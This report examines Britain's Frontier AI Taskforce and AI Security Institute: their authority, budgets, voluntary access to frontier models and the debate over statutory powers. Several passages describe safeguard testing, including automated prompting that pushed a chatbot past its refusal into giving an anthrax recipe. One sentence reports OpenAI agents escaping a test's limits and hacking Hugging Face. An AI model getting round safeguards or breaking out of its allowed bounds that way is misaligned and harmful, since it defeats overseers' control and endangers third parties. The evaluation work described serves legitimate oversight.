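# Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce as a startup inside government: how it worked, its precedents, and whether the form can be copied

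## What the Frontier AI Taskforce was, and the units it is compared with

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small unit inside the British government that built a team to test the most advanced artificial intelligence systems for dangerous abilities. Ministers announced it in the spring of 2023 and that November made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The institute still exists and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government". Units of this kind are small teams within the state with a senior politician as sponsor, their own money, leaders from outside the civil service and faster hiring than the department around them. Britain had already set up similar units with the Government Digital Service in 2011 and the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, as had the United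 States with its Digital Service in 2014.

### Frontier AI and the case for government testers

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the best models of the day. Which models qualify therefore changes over time. In 2023 they were mostly large language models, the systems underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then trains it further on smaller, curated data to steer how it behaves. Nobody programs the resulting abilities one by one, so somebody has to try a new model to learn what it can do. The paper acknowledged that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a bigger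 model would gain, and that researchers and users frequently found surprising ones that testing before release had missed.

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Taskforce, listed its first priorities for evaluation. Testers would look for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, for harm to society, for weak safeguards, and for signs that a system might deceive its operators or copy itself beyond their control.

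The Institute tests both the safeguards and the abilities of AI models. In one safeguards test, described in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, four of the Institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. To test ability, staff gave models a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. Neither kind of test ends in a pass or a fail, and DSIT said from the start that the Institute would not certify any model as safe or decide whether a company could release it.

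Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that the state should test AI for safety because the only people doing so were the organisations developing it. Competition pushed those organisations to build the best models quickest, he said, and the country should not rely on them to mark their own homework. This slightly overstated the case, since the Taskforce had already announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a non-profit whose staff had tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release. DSIT said more carefully that a few private organisations evaluated the most advanced systems, that most of the work went on inside the leading companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

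Independence from the developers does not by itself require a government unit, since groups like ARC Evals exist. The national security argument for one is stronger. DSIT held that only governments could run some of the tests, because the testers would need very sensitive knowledge. For example, testers have to know how a biological weapon is really made to judge whether a chatbot's instructions would help.

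### From the Taskforce to the Institute

The unit's original job was rather different. The government first mentioned it in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence policy, and on 24 April Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave it an initial £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Foundation Model Taskforce, as it was then called, would build "sovereign" British capability in AI and spread the technology through public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The plan included safety, but also productivity, procurement and national prestige.

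By June 2023 the emphasis had shifted towards safety. On 18 June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth, a technology investor, would be chair and that safety research ahead of the summit would be a key focus for the coming months. The Indian Express traces the Institute to a Downing Street meeting in late May, where Sunak recalled the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him that the pace of development surprised even them. The meeting may well explain the turn towards safety, but it cannot explain why the unit existed, because the government had announced the money a month earlier.

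The Taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023 and kept it for eight weeks. On 2 November, as the summit at Bletchley Park closed, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented this as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing", with Hogarth staying on as chair. The research team moved to the Institute, while the rest of the original mission, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. Ministers had therefore made testing permanent, although it had hardly featured in the April plan.

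Labour won the July 2024 election, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the Institute's work would not change. But the same announcement excluded bias from its focus, though DSIT's founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out that most recently, in July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

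Burnham also created an "AI Taskforce" to drive AI strategy across government, but it is a different unit from the 2023 taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows they are separate, since Leung took one post at the Institute and another as security adviser at the 2026 AI Taskforce.

### How an ordinary department works

A British department's ministers set its policy, defend that policy in public and answer to Parliament for the department. Below them is the permanent secretary, a career official who stays on when the government changes. The permanent secretary is normally also the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for how the department spends its money. An accounting officer who thinks a plan is improper or poor value can refuse to go ahead until the minister orders it in writing, and the order normally becomes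 public.

The Treasury fixes each department's budget and sets a limit below which the department can approve its own projects. Above that limit, officials have to write a business case and get the Treasury's consent. The business case justifies the need, compares the options and costs the preferred one. Anything novel or contentious needs consent whatever its size.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. In practice that means an advertisement, a sift of the applications, a panel interview and security checks, which together can take months. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows certain exceptions, mostly for temporary posts. The founder of a technology company can hire a friend and rent servers within days, but the government's rules exist to make civil servants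 account for such decisions.

The Taskforce escaped none of this on paper. A background note to its first progress report stated that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the usual Treasury controls applied to its spending. "Startup" therefore cannot mean exemption. Whatever set the unit apart has to lie in how it worked within those rules, and there are four places to look:

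- authority, meaning whose backing allowed the unit to get its way with other departments and with companies
- money, meaning how much it had and who could release it
- leadership, meaning who ran it and where they came from
- hiring, meaning how it recruited specialists whom a department could not normally attract

### The Vaccine Taskforce, the Government Digital Service and the US Digital Service

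Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had the idea for the Vaccine Taskforce by the end of March 2020, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Ministers set it up in early April as a temporary unit of the business department. Its main task was to get the British population a COVID-19 vaccine. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it from May to December 2020. She reported directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Government's Vaccines Taskforce has worked decisively and at great pace*. The unit was small for the sums it handled. In July 2020 it agreed a £5.2 billion business case with the Treasury, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Its specialists put the chance of any single candidate working at between 5 and 10 per cent, so they sifted about 200 candidates and backed several,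 with outline deals for seven vaccines by mid-November. The Vaccine Taskforce closed in September 2022, and permanent bodies took over its duties.

Ministers founded the Government Digital Service (GDS) in the Cabinet Office in 2011, after the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox had urged them to put a single team in charge of the government's online presence. It was not a response to an emergency. GDS replaced many departmental websites with one, GOV.UK, which opened in October 2012. It then rebuilt services such as applications and renewals, and set standards that other departments had to meet. Within a few years it employed several hundred people. Labour moved it to DSIT in 2024, as BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* recounts, and Burnham moved it to the culture and digital department in July 2026.

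The United States Digital Service (USDS) grew out of the effort to repair HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans were to buy health insurance under President Barack Obama's reforms. The site broke down when it opened in October 2013, and a group of engineers, several from Silicon Valley, came in to fix it. In August 2014 the White House made the arrangement permanent and placed the new unit in the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the president's office that oversees federal spending. USDS lent small teams of engineers and designers to agencies with troubled systems. In its later years it had around 200 staff, most on terms of a few years. In January 2025 President Donald Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service.

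Of the three, the Vaccine Taskforce is the one the government chose as a model. Ministers cited its success when they announced the money in April 2023, and in June they promised that the AI unit would have the same "agility and delegated authority". The parallel was closest in April, when the AI unit, like the Vaccine Taskforce, was meant to work with industry to secure a technology that Britain wanted. It fits the later Taskforce less well, because testing involves no product to buy and has no end point, and the AI unit had about a fiftieth of the money. Even so, both units had an outside chair and a line to the prime minister, and both worked in great haste.

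Observers drew the comparison with the digital units. When Burnham moved responsibility for AI to the centre of government, Heloise Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government think tank, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, cited GDS as a warning. GDS had also sat in the Cabinet Office, and had struggled to change how the rest of government used technology. The American body whose work is closest to that of the AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. USDS resembles the Institute only in form, through its staffing. Some of the Institute's researchers gave up far higher pay at AI companies and call their time there a "tour of duty", as USDS recruits did.

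A few people connect these units directly. Henry de Zoete, who led the setting up of the Institute as Sunak's adviser on AI, had earlier spent three years on the advisory board of GDS, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he had also founded a technology company and that he became the Institute's director in August 2026. The links to the pandemic are less direct. Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team, and Nate Burnikell, its head of safety, had worked in the joint Downing Street and Cabinet Office COVID-19 Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Both had seen Whitehall improvise quickly, but neither post was in the Vaccine Taskforce.

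## Authority: the line to the Prime Minister and the lack of legal powers

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The head of a small team in a British department would normally report to a director, who reports to a director general, who reports to the permanent secretary. Anything that needs the Prime Minister's attention has to pass through those offices first, and much of it never gets there. No law gave the Taskforce any powers, so nearly all its authority came from Hogarth's direct access to the Prime Minister.

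### The mandate and what it obtained

On 12 September 2023, eleven weeks into the job, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had been instructed to report to Sunak and the technology secretary and to "rapidly build out a research team" that could help the government work out the right guardrails for AI (transcript, *Large language models*, 2023). He called the core objective "state capacity", meaning enough people inside government who understood the technology to judge it. He contrasted AI with embryology, because Britain's universities had plenty of expertise when the country wrote its rules on IVF, whereas the leading AI researchers had moved into private companies.

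Some of the peers thought the mandate too narrow. Baroness Harding, who had run the government's COVID-19 testing programme, pointed out that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and said Hogarth seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. He replied that national security risks came first because delay there could be harmful and the Prime Minister's summit was seven weeks away, and that uses of AI in public services would follow. The unit never took up that work, since the Institute took over only the testing. The Prime Minister's timetable was probably a large part of the reason.

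The line to Sunak had already helped the Taskforce by the time of the hearing. Ollie Ilott, its director, had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office. The Taskforce thanked Sunak for releasing him, and it is hard to see who else could have. Sunak had also announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give the Taskforce deep access to their models. No 10's data science team worked with the new researchers to get them computing power. The director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser joined the advisory board. Its other members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led safety work on language models at OpenAI.

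Sunak deserves only part of the credit, because the companies had their own reasons to agree. In the spring of 2023 several of their chief executives were publicly asking governments to regulate AI, and a British team that wanted to test models but had no power to block them was about the mildest oversight on offer.

Despite the Taskforce's line to the Prime Minister, DSIT's ministers and permanent secretary remained answerable to Parliament for it, as they were for any other team in the department. MPs would therefore normally question them about the Taskforce, rather than the Prime Minister, whose backing mattered most to it. Appointees had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on the jobs they could take afterwards.

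The Institute is close to the centre of government, but it has not always answered MPs quickly. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the Institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that his Commons committee had asked in July to meet the Institute, heard nothing definite until September, and was then offered a date when MPs would be away. This may simply have been a scheduling mix-up, but Byrne could only ask again and copy in the minister.

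Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence beside Hogarth, favoured sponsorship from the top. At Amazon, he said, machine learning projects had needed executives who understood them before anyone else would support them. But he warned that a central group of specialists, though good at bringing expertise into an organisation quickly, struggles to spread it to everybody else. This mattered less to the Taskforce, which dealt mainly with companies outside government, than to the digital units, for which it was the main problem.

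### The sponsors of the other three units

Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, was GDS's sponsor. In 2010 he asked Martha Lane Fox, then the government's unpaid "digital champion", to review Directgov, the main government website for the public. Departments then ran hundreds of websites of their own. That autumn she went well beyond the review's subject and proposed to Maude a central team that would control how people used every government service online. She wanted its chief executive to have absolute authority over the design of those services and the power to direct all government spending online.

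Lane Fox had therefore asked for formal powers from the start, as well as a minister's support. Maude hired Mike Bracken, who had led digital development at the Guardian, to run GDS. Maude was a less powerful sponsor than a prime minister, but he held the same post for the whole five-year parliament, which is unusual in Britain. He was also already running a programme to cut the cost of central government, so he had a use for a team that could tell a bad IT contract from a good one.

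USDS had the backing of a president who had just been badly embarrassed by the launch of HealthCare.gov. Only six people enrolled through the site on the day it opened in October 2013. Dozens of contractors had built parts of it, but none was responsible for making the whole thing work. Obama called in Jeffrey Zients, a businessman and former acting head of the Office of Management and Budget, to direct a rescue. Todd Park, the government's chief technology officer, recruited a handful of engineers, including Mikey Dickerson, who had kept large websites running at Google.

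The engineers' first steps were fairly basic. They installed monitoring so everyone could see which parts of the system were failing, and held daily meetings where the contractors had to explain what was broken and who would fix it. Whoever knew most about a fault did the talking, whatever their rank. By early December the site could handle tens of thousands of users at a time, and by the following April about eight million people had signed up for insurance through it and the equivalent state-run sites. Dickerson became the first head of USDS that August.

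The unit's place in the Office of Management and Budget gave it some authority of its own, because that office reviews every agency's budget request before the president sends it to Congress, and agencies are reluctant to antagonize it. But during the rescue, the president had been watching a single website, and everyone involved knew it. A permanent unit with projects in many agencies could not expect that attention for each one.

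Boris Johnson sponsored the Vaccine Taskforce, but the panel of ministers beneath him was just as important. This small group, which included the business secretary and a Treasury minister, decided which vaccines to back. Ordinarily such a proposal would have gone from one department to another for separate clearance. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, list this fast ministerial approval among the reasons for the unit's success, along with a ring-fenced budget and levers in several departments. They want the 2026 AI Taskforce to have the same, so they have an interest in the comparison, but they are right about the panel. It allowed Bingham's team to get decisions without the prime minister following every negotiation, which no prime minister could do.

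Hogarth had a line to the Prime Minister much like Bingham's, but he had no equivalent panel of ministers who could commit the government on the Taskforce's advice, perhaps naturally, since the government had much less to commit to.

### What each unit could make others do

A sponsor's backing is useful mainly when somebody would rather refuse. GDS had the most formal ways of dealing with a department that resisted. From 2010 the Treasury required departments to get Cabinet Office approval for technology projects above a threshold, which was about £5 million for most IT and about £100,000 for websites and online services. GDS reviewed the proposals. A department that went ahead without approval would be spending irregularly, and its accounting officer might have to explain that to Parliament.

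GDS could use this power to change a project as well as to stop it. Its reviewers could require a department to break up a huge contract, or to test a prototype before ordering a complete system. In 2014 the Cabinet Office turned some of these preferences into general rules, including a ban on IT contracts worth more than £100 million unless there was an exceptional reason.

GDS also controlled GOV.UK. Once the site had replaced departments' own websites, departments needed GDS's approval to offer new services to the public there. From April 2014 new services had to meet the Digital by Default Service Standard, a list of 26 requirements, including ones on user research, security and the team's ability to keep improving the service after it opened. A panel assessed the larger services, and any that failed had to fix their problems before launching fully. These powers worked because GDS controlled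 things departments needed, but they also caused resentment and depended on Maude's willingness to defend them.

USDS had no comparable veto. It mostly worked in agencies whose leaders had invited it, sometimes with White House encouragement. These invitations were not always entirely voluntary, because an agency head who refused help would have had to justify that decision if a project then failed as HealthCare.gov had. But USDS could do little in an agency that did not want it, since its engineers depended on the agency's staff for access to systems and contracts. Its Digital Services Playbook recommended 13 practices drawn from successful projects, but agencies did not have to follow them. USDS ended up working where things were already going wrong.

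The Vaccine Taskforce dealt with companies, as the AI unit later would, and it had money to spend on them. Manufacturers wanted advance orders and help with factories and clinical trials. In return, the government could ask for doses and early delivery and write both into a contract. Companies that signed were legally bound by these terms, regardless of their opinion of the Prime Minister.

The AI Taskforce of 2023 had no such powers. It did not approve anyone's spending or control a website that the companies needed, and it could not have bought influence over firms that were raising billions of dollars from investors. It could offer them the government's goodwill and free testing by people with access to secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. USDS is the nearest comparison because it also depended on others' willingness to work with it, but it worked with agencies whose heads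 served the same president. The leading AI companies were mostly American, and a British prime minister could flatter or embarrass them but had no power to give them orders.

### Voluntary access from 2023 to 2026

Sunak tried to turn the companies' early promises into firmer commitments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Six days later, Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, told MPs that nine leading developers had agreed with the G7 countries and a few others, including Singapore, South Korea and Australia, that governments would test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release (transcript of the hearing, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

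Clifford's reasoning began with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in the summer of 2022 and then tested for six months, mostly with its own staff and a few contractors. He thought this was responsible but hard to repeat, partly because companies lacked the state's secret knowledge of the worst threats and partly because of competition. OpenAI had had the market nearly to itself with GPT-4, but each month spent testing the next model would be a month without customers while rivals caught up.

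He also said that governments needed to test a model in at least the form the public would get. If people would use it through a chatbot, testers should have the chatbot, and if customers could retrain it on their own data, testers should be able to do so too. A model that anyone could download needed to be tested in full. The Institute's agreements also included what he called logging-free access, meaning that a company would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of its model. This also protected Britain, because a good test question about a biological weapon may contain information that nobody should pass on.

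Clifford mentioned no penalty for a company that broke its word. The agreement also did not cover Chinese developers. He said this was because they and the Western companies served separate markets, so no government could sensibly put both under one testing regime. The Institute can examine a Chinese model without permission if its developer has put it online for anyone to download, but only after release.

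The first problem arose within months. In 2024 the same Commons committee found that the Institute had been unable to get some developers' models for the testing that was meant to be a focus of its work, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access, in breach of the Bletchley agreement. Access then improved, and by the end of that year the Institute and its American counterpart had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

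In April 2026 voluntary access looked like a considerable success. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. The Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express, and published its findings six days after the announcement. No law required Anthropic to share anything. The company evidently valued the Institute's opinion, but the Institute's researchers still received no information about how the leading models were trained.

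The next test was of the American government's willingness. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for general use. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order applied to foreigners inside the United States and even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it suspended access for everyone. Ten days earlier the White House had issued an executive order that envisaged developers voluntarily showing powerful models to the US government before anyone else, with a classified threshold for which models counted.

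Four days after Lutnick's letter, a British minister correctly told the House of Lords that the Institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But Coleman and Lawrence write that the controls then cut the Institute off, as an order against all foreign nationals would. The University of Surrey, in a summary of its own policy paper on the episode, says the controls ended on 1 July.

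Washington kept some of its new influence afterwards. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that the companies now needed explicit government approval for the partners who received their most capable cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and called the companies' participation voluntary. The British government seemed unworried. In August, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described Britain as the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*.

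An exception came within weeks. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model, which turned out to be Mythos 5.1, for British testing. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

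The request was about who reviewed models first, so it was narrower than a ban. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted an American official who said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told MPs that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, but that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The official's and de Zoete's statements can both be true if the Americans had finished with GPT-6 Astra sooner. A delay can still do as much damage as a refusal when a company plans to release a model in a few weeks.

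On 12 October Narayan announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as the end of an American block on all testing bodies outside the United States, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that the Institute lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan was also vague about which models the Institute was testing. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the September reports had been about OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the newest models. Asked about relying on another country's technology, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

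### The argument over legal powers

Labour came to power in 2024 having promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In March 2025 an MP asked about giving the Institute regulatory powers, and the junior technology minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government would bring forward legislation and consult the public on it (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked in July whether the Institute would get statutory powers, she did not mention a bill and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The financial regulator would oversee a bank's chatbot, for example. By September there was still no bill or consultation, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* pointed out, though polls showed that three-quarters of the public supported statutory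 powers for the Institute.

A peer made perhaps the best argument for such powers in a question during the June 2026 debate. The peer said that the Institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this. She replied that the Institute had tested both models, that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on protecting themselves, and that basic precautions reduce many of the new threats. Her answer was reasonable on hacking but did not address the dangerous substances, and it left the decision to release a model entirely with the company that profits from it.

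Regulating AI at the point of use also leaves a gap. The financial regulator can tell a bank how to use a chatbot, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether a model that helps with biological weapons should go on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, made a similar criticism in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing and set conditions for their release.

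MPs on the Commons business committee reached much the same view in November. They had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, they asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could require independent checks on safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. They wanted this regulator to be separate from the Institute, which would keep supplying the technical evidence. The committee thought ministers should decide how much risk the country accepts.

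The separation is meant to answer the main objection, that companies are open with the Institute because it cannot punish them. Some evidence from Europe supports this objection. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, yet RUSI found developers reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. Reluctance matters less when the law can overcome it, but a company can obey the law and still do the minimum, and outside testers get more from engineers who want to know what they find. Splitting the two bodies would help only if companies believed they were really separate. If the Institute's findings went straight to a regulator that could stop a release, a sensible company lawyer would treat the two as one.

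British law also has limited force abroad. A statute could have dealt with the problem in 2024, when companies that wanted British customers held back models they had agreed to share, but it would have done little in June 2026. Had British law required Anthropic to give the Institute access to Mythos 5, the company would have had to break either that law or Lutnick's order, and it would fairly obviously have obeyed the order. Parliament could then have fined Anthropic or shut it out of the British market, but neither would have given the Institute access to the model.

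People trying to solve this problem tend to look for bargaining power abroad. The University of Surrey's paper recommends replacing commercial contracts with guarantees of access negotiated between governments. Coleman and Lawrence would offer American companies favourable terms for building data centres in Britain in exchange for guaranteed access, so that the companies have a reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. It is not clear how much leverage this would give Britain. The Oxford Martin School puts Britain's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 4 per cent, with only around 0.1 per cent under its sovereign control. The next American administration may not honour a guarantee, and even the one that gave it may change its mind.

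Britain could still have both a law and an understanding with Washington, and events have pushed ministers some way towards a law. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan that September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had already told Reuters that Britain could regulate if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public.

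Andy Burnham has mostly relied on the same method as Sunak. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to press them on the risks, asked the companies to be transparent, and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The committee gives AI a more regular place at the top of government than Hogarth's reporting line did, but the companies can still turn him down.

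The most concrete change is an amendment on AI that the government added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026. Observers disagree about how much it would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presented it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, which is closer to Narayan's description of the plan a week earlier. In the Lords, the engineer Lionel Tarassenko proposed three further amendments on statutory powers for the Institute itself (Mondaq, *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*). The reach of the government's amendment will depend partly on secondary legislation, on which ministers still have to consult the industry.

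## The £100 million and the rules for spending it

The Taskforce could not compel companies to act, but it had £100 million before it had a chair, a research team or a detailed plan. In April 2023, ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for large AI models and on buying AI for public services, which would give British companies a customer, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, but five months later Ian Hogarth was spending it mainly on researchers.

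### How the purpose changed

The April plan treated safety largely as a means of getting AI adopted. Ministers argued that businesses and the public would use AI only if they trusted it, so the Taskforce would work with the industry to make it reliable. They also wanted the unit to help direct about £900 million that the government had already set aside for computing, including a new supercomputer.

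The £100 million started to go towards a research team, which Sunak had told Hogarth to build, although no minister ever announced that the money had a new purpose. When the UK government appointed Hogarth in June, it still described the money as a way to seize the opportunities of AI as well as to make it safer, and presented safety research only as a focus for the coming months. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Baroness Harding asked Hogarth in September how he intended to spend the money, and he said "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government". Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, doubted that it could all go on salaries, and he replied that he was only describing the spending so far. He had only ten specialists at the time, so most of the £100 million must still have been unspent.

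Ministers gave differing accounts of the unit that autumn. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the Lords in a written answer in Hansard that its core mission was to help the public and private sectors use AI safely and to evaluate the risks of the newest models. He said it was not competing with AI companies to build such models, which ruled out the most ambitious reading of April's promise of "sovereign" capability. In another answer, on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament, a minister said the Prime Minister had launched the Taskforce in June to build a research team that could evaluate risk. It had actually launched in April, and the answer did not mention public services.

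Camrose later conceded in a parliamentary hearing that the government had shifted its emphasis towards safety after its March 2023 white paper on regulating AI. He thought the paper's tone, though not its content, had perhaps favoured innovation at the expense of safety.

Sunak changed the money's purpose through his instructions to Hogarth, and DSIT formalised the change in November, when it gave the Institute the safety work and kept the rest as ordinary policy. He did not need Parliament's permission, because MPs approve a department's money under broad headings and ministers can usually redirect it within a heading without another vote. By November DSIT was citing the whole £100 million as evidence that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country, although in April ministers had wanted to use some of it for procurement.

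The change probably did less harm to the original aims than it might seem. In April 2023 the government also launched BridgeAI, a separate £100 million programme to help industries that had been slow to adopt AI, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard.

### Delegated authority and Treasury controls

In June ministers promised the Taskforce the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce said it faced the same Treasury controls as the rest of DSIT. Both statements could be true, although they appear to conflict.

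In Whitehall, delegated authority is what a department may spend without asking the Treasury, and the permanent secretary passes parts of it down to directors. DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, could therefore give the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, a budget and let him make quick decisions within it, as she could for any other director. Hogarth could set priorities, but as an unpaid chair from outside the civil service he would not normally have authorised spending himself.

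The Vaccine Taskforce had no exemption either. The business department's permanent secretary was accountable for its multibillion-pound budget, and the Treasury had to approve its business case. Its advantage was fast approval from a panel of ministers. The AI unit had no such panel, so the promise of "the same" delegated authority was an exaggeration. A proposal that was unusual or above DSIT's limit still had to go through the ordinary approval process.

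In practice, the Taskforce had three advantages over an ordinary team. It had a budget before it had to justify a particular use for it, it could change that use when the Prime Minister's priorities changed, and officials elsewhere knew that he was interested. It also avoided some of the cost of computing, which is one of the largest in AI research. It borrowed capacity through No 10's data science team, and DSIT then promised the Institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers with a separate budget and a business case that somebody else had to write. The £100 million therefore understates what the government was putting into the work.

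The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research and opened in January 2023, had a real exemption. Its own Act of Parliament freed it from the usual procurement rules and from freedom of information requests. Matt Clifford, who advised on setting up the Taskforce, was ARIA's chair. But ARIA took almost two years to open after it was announced, and the Taskforce could not have waited that long because it had to be ready for a summit in November.

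The Institute continued under the ordinary rules. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) still listed the permanent secretary, by then Emran Mian, as its principal accounting officer, and its funding still needed the agreement of the Treasury and Parliament.

### The budgets from 2023 to 2030

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the £100 million covered five years, or £20 million a year on average. He argued that this was not a lot of money compared with the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, which had about £7 billion a year.

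He was probably wrong about the period. The £100 million most likely covered two financial years, 2023–24 and 2024–25. In November 2023 DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the Institute could show that it still needed the money. If the £100 million had been meant to last until 2028, the Institute would not have needed a new commitment starting in 2025. The government's spending plans at the time also ended in March 2025.

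The November promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it gave no amount, had a condition attached, and came when an election was due within little more than a year. Labour won that election and continued the funding, but set its own terms for it.

| Financial years | Planned funding | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 (probable period) | £100 million in total | April 2023 |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | April 2025 |
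| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | June and October 2025 |
| No period given | £120 million extra | October 2026 |

DSIT's research allocations for 2025–26 gave the Institute its own line, about half the size of the budget for the national measurement laboratories. The next £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Labour's programme to get more AI built and used in Britain. Sunak had also funded safety work with money announced for AI adoption.

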